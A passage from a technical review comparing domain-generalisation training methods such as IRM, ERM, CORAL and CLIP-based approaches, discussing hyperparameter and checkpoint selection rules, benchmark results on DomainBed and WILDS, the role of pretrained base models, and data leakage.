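Some later methods do beat ERM. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies for a ResNet-50 on the four smaller datasets. ERM gets 68.9%, IRM 68.5%, GroupDRO 67.6% and CORAL 70.3%. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of the training run, gets 72.0%. The paper's own method, RC-Align, gets 73.0%. It aligns the features of images that share a label but come from different environments, blends training examples, and simulates the shift to a new environment during training. On VLCS, adding only the feature alignment to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. A loss that uses environment labels can therefore improve a pretrained network, but IRM has not been shown to do so in six years of further work.

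### Three rules for choosing the settings

Someone who trains a network must pick a learning rate, a penalty weight and a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at some point during training). The usual way is to try several and keep whichever does best on validation data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation no such data exist, so a substitute is needed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

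- **Training-environment validation.** Set aside 20% of the data from each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave one environment out.** For each combination of settings, train several models, each without one of the training environments, and test each model on the environment it missed. Keep the settings with the best average and retrain on everything.
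- **Test-environment validation**, also known as the oracle. Keep the model that does best on data from the test environment itself. They allowed one look per draw of settings, 20 in all, and considered only the final checkpoint.

The rule changes the ranking of ERM and IRM:

| Rule | All seven datasets: ERM / IRM | Colored MNIST: ERM / IRM | Five pretrained datasets: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
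| Training-environment validation | 67.0 / 66.0 | 52.0 / 51.8 | 63.8 / 62.5 |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8 / 62.9 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 62.9 / 61.2 |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9 / 69.2 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 65.3 / 63.2 |

IRM leads on the overall average only under oracle selection, and that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the network is small and not pretrained. On the five datasets with a pretrained ResNet-50, IRM trails under every selection rule, with the largest gap (2.1 points) under oracle selection.

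A gain that appears only under oracle selection is of little practical use, because anyone with labelled data from the test environment could train on that data. Oracle selection can also lead to unfair comparisons. Comparing IRM's oracle result of 69.2 with ERM's ordinary result of 67.0 suggests a gain of 2.2 points, but ERM gets 68.9 with the same access to test data, which reduces the gain to 0.3 points.

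On Colored MNIST, when colour reverses at test, oracle selection gives an IRM model with 65.2% accuracy, while training-environment validation gives one with 10.1%. The better model is among the 20 candidates, but a model that uses colour scores higher on validation data from the training environments. Leaving one environment out for validation doesn't help either, because there are only two training environments, which leaves only one for IRM to train on and none to compare it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

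### Choosing among the checkpoints of a single run

DomainBed's rules choose the settings and the checkpoint together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied the choice of checkpoint alone. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita with ERM, IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO and CORAL. They did 540 runs and saved 51 checkpoints in each.

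On average, about four checkpoints per run came within half a point of the best validation accuracy on the training environments. Among these checkpoints, validation accuracy was almost no help in predicting which would do best in the new environment. Depending on the dataset, the rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy in the new environment was between −0.05 and 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

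They therefore tried a different tie-break, which picks the near-tied checkpoint whose predicted probabilities best fit the validation data. On Office-Home and Terra Incognita, this also improved the fit in the new environments. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so it may not have improved. Of all 540 runs, 76 lost a point or more.

The requirement of near-best accuracy is essential. Without it, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy selects the network before any fine-tuning in 94% of the Office-Home runs. That network has an untrained head and spreads its confidence thinly over 65 labels, so its low confidence roughly matches its low accuracy, which is about 2.5% in the new environments.

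A rule for selecting checkpoints needs an assumption about new environments, just as a training loss does. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no rule based on the training environments can always pick the best checkpoint. If two checkpoints label an image differently, either label could be right in a new environment.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that a better choice of checkpoint would not bring an OOD loss up to ERM's accuracy. V-REx reached 57.6% on Office-Home, compared with 65.8% for ERM, and 40.5% on Terra Incognita, compared with 46.2%. Four rules for choosing the checkpoint, two of which used an extra held-out environment, changed each of these figures by less than a point.

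However, part of the gap between ERM and V-REx comes from settings. The averages include runs with penalty weights drawn at random from 0.1 to 100,000, including bad draws. In Yeom and colleagues' results with tuned settings for each method, V-REx averages 69.0% and ERM 68.9%. A poor penalty weight therefore lowers V-REx's accuracy far more than a poor checkpoint does.

On Office-Home, IRM checkpoints with almost the same validation accuracy could have very different test losses. Within a single run, such checkpoints differed by 11.4 on average, compared with 0.12 for ERM, though a few extreme runs may account for much of the IRM average.

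Averaging checkpoints improved accuracy more than any tie-break for choosing a single one. In a separate set of 180 Office-Home runs, Liu, Li and colleagues averaged the weights of several checkpoints and recomputed the network's normalisation statistics on training data, which raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.6%.

### WILDS: validation data from other new environments

DomainBed has few environments, and they are often very different from one another, such as sketches and photographs. The WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues has more realistic shifts and, in most of its datasets, many more environments. This makes it possible to use a better selection rule, which validates models on a third set of environments separate from the training and test sets, such as the 32 extra cameras in the wildlife task. This rule is a realistic substitute for the oracle, but it uses labelled environments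 that could have been used for training.

The table covers the datasets on which they ran all four methods, except the wildlife photographs. Higher scores are better in every row, but the rows use different measures.

| Task and shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images, new experiments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
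| Land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Sentiment of reviews, new users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

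Some of these models were not pretrained on ImageNet. The molecule task, for instance, uses a graph network, and the comment and review tasks use DistilBERT, a pretrained language model.

With the wildlife photographs included, IRM scores below ERM on eight of the nine datasets. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the tissue slides, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 6.4 points for ERM and 8.1 for IRM, both larger than the gap between the two methods' scores. The difference on the cell images is clear, because IRM's accuracy is almost three quarters lower than ERM's and the runs barely vary. Better validation data did not remove IRM's disadvantage, so the selection problem on Colored MNIST can't be the whole explanation.

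The exception is the toxic-comment dataset, where the test environments are the same demographic groups as in training, and the score is the accuracy on the worst-performing group. GroupDRO is designed for this and gains 14 points. IRM and CORAL gain about 10, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their code, which sampled examples from the minority group more often, rather than to the penalties.

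In DomainBed, validating on data from the training environments selected better models than validating on held-out environments, but in WILDS, validating on new environments worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of environments may matter, because one unseen camera among hundreds is fairly representative of the next, while cartoons are a poor guide to sketches when a dataset has only a few image styles.

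### The base model against the training loss

DomainBed and WILDS each fixed the base model for a dataset and varied the loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, varied both. They fine-tuned seven pretrained image models with five methods: GroupDRO, CORAL, and ERM with each of three kinds of data augmentation. The models differed in architecture (ResNet-50 or a vision transformer), in the amount of pretraining data (1.3 million or 14.2 million ImageNet images) and in whether pretraining used labels.

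To compare the choice of base model with the choice of method, we average the scores over the five methods to get one number per base model, and over the seven base models to get one number per method. The table shows the difference in points between the best and worst averages in each set.

| Dataset | Across base models | Across methods | Across methods, without GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
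| Satellite land use, worst region | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tissue slides | 12.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Wildlife photographs (macro F1) | 13.2 | 19.0 | 1.6 |
| DomainNet | 9.2 | 8.0 | 1.6 |

The base model mattered more than the training method on four of the five datasets. The exception is the wildlife data, where GroupDRO scored half as high as the other methods. Without GroupDRO, the base model matters more on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. The comparison slightly favours the base model, but not enough to reverse the result. A range over seven options tends to be wider than a range over five, and on the tissue slides a single weak base model accounts for most of the spread.

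A small average gain across methods can hide real gains for particular combinations of method, base model and dataset. CORAL was the best method on the wildlife photographs for six of the seven base models. On DomainNet, CORAL reached 52.1% with a vision transformer pretrained with labels on the larger ImageNet, compared with 47.8% for the best ERM variant. GroupDRO was the best method on Waterbirds for six of the seven base models. No base model was best on every dataset. A transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches of images did best on tissue slides and satellite images, but worst on wildlife photographs.

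Liu, Xu and colleagues report IRM only for each benchmark's default network, not across this grid. On those default networks, augmentation alone made a larger difference than any of the invariance penalties. On the tissue slides, ERM scored 70.8% and IRM 64.2%. Standard augmentation raised ERM to 82.0%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, raised it to 91.8%.

### Do these benchmarks test what IRM is for?

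There is a serious objection to concluding from these results that IRM failed. IRM is meant for data with a spurious feature that misleads the model at test time. If a benchmark has no such feature, ERM's better score is little evidence of how the two methods compare when there is one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how image and label are related.

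A benchmark is suitable for testing IRM only if ignoring the spurious feature improves test accuracy. Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training, and shape agrees 75% of the time in both training and test. The model with the highest training accuracy follows colour whenever the two disagree, so its test accuracy equals the share of test images on which colour agrees with the label. If that share is 80%, accuracy drops by five points, which looks like a robustness problem. But a model that ignores colour gets only 75%, so IRM would score lower if it worked as intended. Ignoring colour helps only when the share falls below 75%.

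One way to detect this is to train many models and compare their accuracy in and out of distribution. If both accuracies rise together, ordinary improvements to training also help in new environments, and ERM is hard to beat. If out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, the models are gaining accuracy from patterns that don't hold in the test environment.

On Colored MNIST, ERM beat IRM in training but did far worse at test. The photographic benchmarks don't show this inverse pattern. In the PACS runs of Liu, Li and colleagues, different selection rules picked checkpoints with average validation accuracies of 61.0%, 85.1% and 93.7%, and their accuracies in the new environment were 52.2%, 73.6% and 80.7%. This is partly because a barely trained network does badly in every environment. Among the near-best checkpoints, where that explanation no longer applies, the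 relation between the two accuracies almost disappears but does not turn negative.

The mix of training environments matters as much as the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments on Colored MNIST with an added environment. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, the baseline methods still did far worse in the environment where the colour relation was reversed than in the others. When the added environment also had a reversed colour relation, most of that difference disappeared.

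The same effect appears in DomainBed's average of 52.0% for ERM on Colored MNIST. ERM gets 10.0% when the reversed environment is held out, but about 73% when it is included in training, because colour then no longer predicts the label in the pooled data. ERM ignores an unstable feature without a penalty term if the training data contradict it strongly enough. To give IRM an advantage, a benchmark therefore has to keep the reversed environment out of training and use training environments that differ enough for IRM to detect the instability.

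The objection limits what we can conclude from ERM's wins, but it isn't evidence that IRM works on pretrained networks. Waterbirds comes closest to a fair test, because its backgrounds mislead the network on the minority groups and the default network is an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Liu, Xu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM, 67.4% for IRM and 91.4% for GroupDRO. IRM's gain over ERM is smaller than the standard deviation across IRM's runs (5.2 points), and its average accuracy is 73.4%, compared with 97.0% for ERM.

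It is also unclear how often real shifts involve a reversal. At a new camera, the bushes are mostly ones the network has never seen, so the old association between a particular bush and impala stops being useful rather than reversing. A model that relied on it loses accuracy, as the wildlife results show, but a penalty that removes the association can help only if the network has learned something better to use instead.

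## Results with stronger image models such as CLIP and DINO

Most of the comparisons so far used a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Newer base models learn from hundreds of millions of images in many styles, so their features are a better starting point for a new environment. An OOD loss therefore has less room to improve accuracy, and accuracy can fall further if fine-tuning damages the features.

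CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, usually from at least 400 million pairs. This is what makes zero-shot use possible.

DINO is trained on images alone, to give similar features to differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same image. It has no text encoder, so it cannot classify images until someone trains at least a linear head on labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning OpenCLIP on the DomainBed datasets

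In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on the 400 million image–caption pairs in LAION-400M. They adapted it to the five larger DomainBed datasets with ERM, CORAL and eight other methods, but not IRM. The table gives accuracy (%) on the hidden environments. The last row shows results for a reference model that was also trained on images from the test environment.

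| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | VLCS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5 | 85.4 | 97.0 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 50.5 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 39.0 | 77.9 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 50.6 | 73.2 | 83.2 | 39.6 | 78.5 | 65.0 |
| MIRO | 57.5 | 85.8 | 96.4 | 54.3 | 81.1 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 63.6 | 88.3 | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Reference model | 70.4 | 86.2 | 97.2 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

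Fine-tuning with ERM lowers mean accuracy by six points compared with using the model zero-shot. Accuracy improves only on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, where zero-shot accuracy is low. The fine-tuned OpenCLIP model is hardly better than the ResNet-50 of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which averaged 63.8% with ERM on the same datasets, although they tuned their settings more thoroughly. Fine-tuning with CORAL gives a mean half a point lower than ERM.

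The most accurate methods keep the model close to its pretrained state. MIRO penalises features that lose information about the pretrained features, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original weights. These and a few similar methods reach a mean accuracy of between 75% and 78%. Some other methods that also limit changes to the pretrained model gain less. Training the head first and then the whole network gives 66.3%, and updating only the attention layers gives 72.7%.

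Part of the damage from ERM may come from the learning rate, which was 0.00005 for most methods. Other researchers have fine-tuned CLIP at a rate fifty times lower, which would probably have preserved more of its features. But the rate can't explain the whole gap, because MIRO used the same one and still scored 9.5 points higher than ERM.

### Images that the base model already matched to their labels

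Teterwak and colleagues then asked which images the adapted models get right. For each test image $x$ with true label $y$, they computed an *alignment score* with the untouched OpenCLIP model:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{g(x)^\top w_y}{\|g(x)\|\,\|w_y\|}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the vector of the image and $w_y$ is the vector of a text such as "A photo of a giraffe". The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is high when pretraining has placed the image close to its label. Their *alignment hypothesis* is that a fine-tuned model will be accurate on an image if and only if this score was high before fine-tuning.

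They removed images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images with scores above 0.40, which often contained the label as written text. They then split the remaining images at a score of 0.21. This cut-off is somewhat subjective, because they chose it after seeing where the accuracy of fine-tuned models began to rise.

| Method | Well aligned (0.21–0.40) | Poorly aligned (0.15–0.21) |
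|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Reference model | 91.0 | 75.8 |

ERM loses eight points on the well-aligned images but only one point on average on the poorly aligned ones. That average combines a gain on Terra Incognita (from 4.5% to 16.5%) with losses of about four or five points on each of the other datasets. CORAL, which matches features across environments, does slightly worse than ERM in both groups. If this matching helped the network to learn new, general features, the benefit should have appeared on the poorly aligned images.

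Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what the model learned in pretraining and largely fail to learn new features that generalise. The reference model's results support this. It scores 75.8% on the poorly aligned images, which shows that a network can learn many of them from suitable examples. CLIPood trails it by 18.7 points on these images but by only 6.3 on the well-aligned ones.

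However, about two thirds of the 18.7-point gap comes from Terra Incognita, where CLIPood gets 19.9% and the reference model 83.2%. Without that dataset, the gap is 7.6 points on poorly aligned images and 0.4 on well-aligned ones, so the two groups still differ, but by much less.

Poorly aligned images are also inherently harder to classify. They tend to show the labelled object small or in a crowded scene, and even the reference model is 15 points less accurate on them. Teterwak and colleagues adapted DINOv2 with MIRO and weight averaging, and it scored 87.4% on the well-aligned images of Office-Home and 58.9% on the poorly aligned ones. These groups came from the alignment scores of a different model, OpenCLIP, so a low alignment score probably reflects some general difficulty as well as a gap in one model's pretraining.

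The model does learn something about the poorly aligned images in PACS from fine-tuning. CLIPood corrected 62 of the 160 zero-shot mistakes on these images and introduced only 15 new ones. On the well-aligned images, where the zero-shot model was already right almost 98% of the time, CLIPood corrected 70 mistakes but introduced 179.

### Linear probes on CLIP, DINOv2 and other models

If the pretrained features are already good, training only a linear classifier on them, known as a linear probe, should work well. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, compared linear probes with specialised methods on the same five datasets. With OpenAI's CLIP, the linear probe averaged 75.7% accuracy, while zero-shot use gave 69.0%. MIRO reached 73.7% and RISE, which trains a network to imitate CLIP, reached 71.5%, although both update far more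 weights than the probe.

Several methods designed specifically for CLIP beat the probe by 2.0 to 3.5 points. They include CLIPood, which scored 78.6%, and CLIP-DTP, which learns varied text prompts and scored 79.2%.

Lyou and colleagues repeated the comparison on other base models. The next table gives average accuracy on the four smaller datasets, ordered by linear-probe accuracy. VL2V is another method that imitates CLIP, and the last column shows Lyou and colleagues' own method.

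| Base model and its pretraining data | Linear probe | MIRO | RISE | VL2V | Text-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 65.4 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 74.1 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| RegNetY, Instagram | 77.5 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Swin, larger ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.2 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| CLIP, image–caption pairs | 80.1 | 78.7 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
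| DINOv2, unlabelled images | 80.1 | 80.9 | 69.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

All three established methods gain most on EfficientNet, the weakest model. On the strongest two, VL2V gains little more than a point, MIRO gains or loses about one, and RISE loses 5 and 10 points. The decline isn't smooth, since MIRO already scores below the probe on DeiT. A more accurate probe also leaves less room for improvement, but that can't explain the losses.

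The table omits ResNet-50 because its probe result is doubtful. Lyou and colleagues report 86.2% on PACS for the probe, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 67.3% for a linear probe and 85.3% for full fine-tuning. The probe results for CLIP and DINOv2 are close to those of other researchers.

Features can support a good linear probe without being invariant. Lyou and colleagues measured how much information features carry about an image's class and its environment. The image features of CLIP and DINOv2 contained a substantial amount of both, while the text features of CLIP and two language models contained almost no information about the environment. A classifier can therefore generalise well on features that still show whether an image is a sketch or a photograph, as long as it does not rely on that information. Removing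 it, as CORAL and domain-adversarial training try to do, is not always necessary.

### A new loss with a large gain

The text-anchored method is the best evidence here that the training loss can still make a large difference. On CLIP it averages 86.3% over all five datasets, 10.6 points above the linear probe and 7.1 above the next-best method. On Terra Incognita it gets 75.1%, compared with 57.3% for the probe.

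The method gives each class a fixed target, or *anchor*, which is the CLIP text vector of "a photo of a" followed by the class name. It then trains the network with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$$

The first term is an ordinary classification loss that scores each class by the cosine between the image's feature vector and its anchor. The second turns the average feature vector of each class towards its anchor. The third rewards a long average vector. Each individual vector has length 1, so the average has length 1 only if they all point in the same direction, while two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71. This term therefore draws all images of a class together, whether sketches, cartoons or photographs.

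The method uses no environment labels, but its third term has a similar aim to matching features across environments within each label. This term accounts for most of the gain. On DomainNet with CLIP, accuracy is 60.3% with the classification loss alone, 75.2% with the third term added, and 75.8% with the second term added as well.

The meaning of the text matters more to the method when there are more classes. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, a ResNet-50 reached 79.0% with CLIP anchors and 76.6% with random vectors as anchors, both above the previous best of 74.4%. Anchors from a language model trained without images worked as well as those from CLIP. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, CLIP anchors gave 58.3% and random anchors 36.4%. Fixed targets are enough when there are few classes, but with hundreds it helps if similar classes have similar targets.

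The results show that it is possible to do better than a cautious linear probe with a strong base model. They are weaker evidence about the loss itself, because the method also adds a small trainable transformer on top of the base model. The gain is also largely confined to classes in the adaptation data. In a separate test, accuracy on those classes rose from 86.1% for untouched CLIP to 90.6%, but accuracy on classes absent from training rose only from 77.6% to 78.8%.

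### Telling the classifier which environment it is in

IRM and related methods try to make a classifier ignore the environment. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead give the classifier a description of the environment during both training and testing. They call this domain-informed ERM (DI-ERM) and compare it with ordinary ERM on pooled data.

They proved that the description cannot lower the minimum possible error if a single rule from image to label is best in every environment. PACS roughly meets this condition, since a picture of a horse is labelled "horse" in any style. The description can still help if the classifier is too simple to represent that rule.

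Suppose the input is one number. In the first environment it lies between 0 and 2, and the label is positive above 1. In the second it lies between 4 and 6, and the label is positive above 5. A single rule can label both environments correctly, but a linear classifier has only one threshold. If 60% of the data come from the first environment, its best threshold is 1. It then labels everything in the second environment positive and gets half of it wrong, which is 20% of all the data. A linear classifier that also receives the environment as an input can shift its threshold and make no errors.

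Zhu and colleagues froze CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 and trained linear heads on the PACS image dataset. DI-ERM added the vector for a short text, such as "a pencil sketch", to the image features.

| Frozen model | Pooled ERM | DI-ERM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0.4 |
| CLIP, medium | 96.7 | 96.8 | 0.1 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
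| DINOv2, medium | 93.8 | 94.1 | 0.4 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3, medium | 91.3 | 94.0 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 | 0.8 |

The gain is zero where pooled ERM is already near the ceiling and larger elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues relate the decline to model size, but the medium DINOv3 gains more than the small one, so room for improvement fits the results better. Almost all of the medium model's 2.7-point gain comes from one environment. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8% when photographs were the hidden style, but changed by less than half a point when any of the other three styles was hidden.

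These experiments did not include IRM, but they show a limitation of PACS as a test for it. A large CLIP model with a linear head trained by pooled ERM gets only 1.4% of the answers wrong. A better way of handling environments could not improve much on that, so a tie between methods on PACS is weak evidence of how they would compare on a harder dataset.

### Video and sound, and the choice of base model

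Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated DomainBed's comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets to compare ERM with eight specialised methods. They gave every method the same hyperparameter search and chose the hyperparameters using validation data from the training environments.

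They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is accurate for only some of the tasks. On HAC, where humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions, the best method using video and sound averaged 71.0%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. Repeated runs had standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.6 points, so the difference is uncertain. The best method beat ERM by 4 to 6 points on films of people working in unfamiliar kitchens, depending on the inputs, and by 8 points on the diagnosis of motor faults.

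The best method changed from task to task, which makes these gains hard to obtain in practice. MBCD, which balances the influence of the different inputs, was best on the kitchen films with video and sound, with 64.9% to ERM's 59.8%. It came last on motor faults, slightly behind ERM, and trailed ERM by three points on sentiment analysis.

One of the eight methods, JAT, is a form of domain-adversarial training. It beat ERM by 0.8 to 4.1 points in every action-recognition comparison with several training environments, and by up to one point on motor faults and sentiment. CORAL did less well against ERM on OpenCLIP. But JAT also beat ERM by 2.3 points with only one training kitchen, where there was no difference between environments to remove, so some of its advantage probably comes from other parts of the method. Its lead on the kitchen films fell from 3.2 points to almost nothing with transformer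 base models for video and sound.

The choice of base model made a much larger difference. The large version of CLIP, without adaptation, got 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above the best trained method and close to the 92.8% of a model trained on the test environment. On the kitchen films, the same CLIP model got only 33.0%. The best model without adaptation there, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, got 39.7%, which was 20 points below ERM on a smaller network pretrained on video.

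No base model was best for every task, as in the experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues. In the linear probes of Lyou and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 80.1% depending only on the frozen model. Comparing a few base models with a linear probe takes little compute, and on these datasets it would usually have improved accuracy more than adding an established OOD method to a weak base model.

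### When pretraining has already covered the test environment

A domain-generalisation benchmark excludes one environment from adaptation, but the base model's pretraining data may already have included similar images, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the excluded environment is the sketches in PACS. If CLIP was pretrained on many sketches with captions such as "drawing of a giraffe", its accuracy on the PACS sketches partly reflects that pretraining. The benchmark then no longer tests whether a model can generalise from photographs, paintings and cartoons to a style absent from its training data.

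Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some test images in LAION-400M, and the hidden environments of PACS resembled their closest matches in the pretraining data more than the environments used for adaptation. Yet having a similar image in the pretraining data only weakly predicted success. When they divided the PACS images by similarity to the nearest pretraining image, accuracy was 97.2% in the more similar group and 95.6% in the less similar group. The alignment score predicted accuracy much better, presumably because a similar image helps little if its caption did not mention the class.

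This comparison only ranks images by how close their nearest match is, so it does not show how CLIP would perform if pretraining had contained no sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting part of the LAION collection into natural images and *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings. New CLIP models were trained on these subsets, so that the styles in the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets were new to them. These models struggled with unfamiliar styles, as earlier models had. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise across styles must therefore come from having seen those styles in pretraining.

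Yu and colleagues argue that leakage can affect ImageNet models too. They compare linear probing, which relies more on pretraining, with full fine-tuning, which relies more on the adaptation data. A higher score for the probe therefore suggests that the test environment was similar to the pretraining data. On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels reached 67.9% with a linear probe and 65.5% with full fine-tuning. On PACS, the probe was slightly better on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but far worse on sketches, where it reached 45.9% and fine-tuning reached 77.1%.

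They recommend base models pretrained without labels, because the probe lost its advantage with those models. On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 pretrained on images alone with MoCo-v2 got 43.4% with a probe and 57.3% with fine-tuning. But weaker features would also remove the probe's advantage, even if leakage stayed the same. DINOv2 was also pretrained without labels, and its linear probe gets 84.5% on Office-Home in the results of Lyou and colleagues, which matches or beats most of the methods that update the whole network. Unlabelled pretraining images can also include sketches and paintings.

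A high score can still be useful despite leakage, since someone who wants to classify sketches benefits from CLIP's experience with them. But leakage favours methods that preserve the base model over those that try to learn something general from the training environments. Terra Incognita seems less affected, since zero-shot accuracy on it is only 33.2%. Every adaptation method that Teterwak and colleagues tested there beat the unadapted model. ERM and CORAL gained about six points, and CLIPood gained 25.

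### IRM on models pretrained without labels

None of these comparisons on CLIP or DINO includes IRM. Teterwak and colleagues ran CORAL, and Dong and colleagues ran an adversarial method. In their image experiments, Lyou and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested none of IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL or standard domain-adversarial training. The closest test is by Yu and colleagues, who ran IRM on two networks that, like DINO, had learned from images without labels: the MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 and a vision transformer pretrained with MoCo-v2's successor, MoCo-v3.

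The table gives their average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, a dataset in which the backgrounds change. The first row is mostly earlier DomainBed results.

| Base model | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 69.6 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50, no labels | 65.7 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Vision transformer, no labels | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 73.8 |

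IRM trails ERM by 2.1 points with the labelled ResNet-50 but by only 0.2 with each of the other two models. Longer training, rather than the change in pretraining, may explain much of this difference. About two thirds of the original gap comes from DomainNet, where DomainBed stopped after 5,000 steps, before the training loss had converged. Yu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on that dataset, as well as changing the pretraining, and IRM's deficit there fell from 7.0 points to 0.2.

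CORAL beats ERM by 2.1 points on the ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, but by only 0.1 on the transformer, the strongest of the three models. SWAD, which averages weights and ignores environment labels, beats ERM by at least two points on all three. IRM's near-tie with ERM is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, which can favour a weak penalty, as it did on Colored MNIST.

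## Results with language models, sensor data and tables

IRM helps little unless some feature misleads the model at test time, and most image benchmarks lack such a feature. Text datasets often contain such features, and researchers can add more, so IRM is more likely to improve on ERM in language tasks. Many networks for sensor data and tables are trained from random weights, so results on these data show how OOD losses compare with ERM without pretraining.

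| Data | What an environment is | Starting network | OOD losses tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy letter pairs | A mix of examples with a weaker or stronger spurious cue | Small, not pretrained | IRM |
| Real sentence pairs | The same | BERT, pretrained on text | IRM |
| Questions with search results | The quality of the search results | Chat models with 7–8 billion parameters | V-REx |
| Muscle signals | A person | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | IRM, CORAL |
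| Brain signals | A way of cleaning the recording | Small, not pretrained | IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL |
| Tables | A region, a type of school, a type of insurance | Not pretrained | IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL, domain-adversarial training |

### Natural language inference, from toy letters to real sentences

In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The public datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. Hypotheses with words such as "not" are more often contradictions, so a model can predict many labels without the premise. Pairs that share many words are more often entailments, although "Don't be a cynic" does not entail "Be a cynic".

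Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM on this task in three increasingly realistic steps. Each step used two training environments of equal size, and the shortcut predicted the label more reliably in one than in the other. They trained IRM with the IRMv1 penalty and ERM in the same way, but with the penalty weight set to zero.

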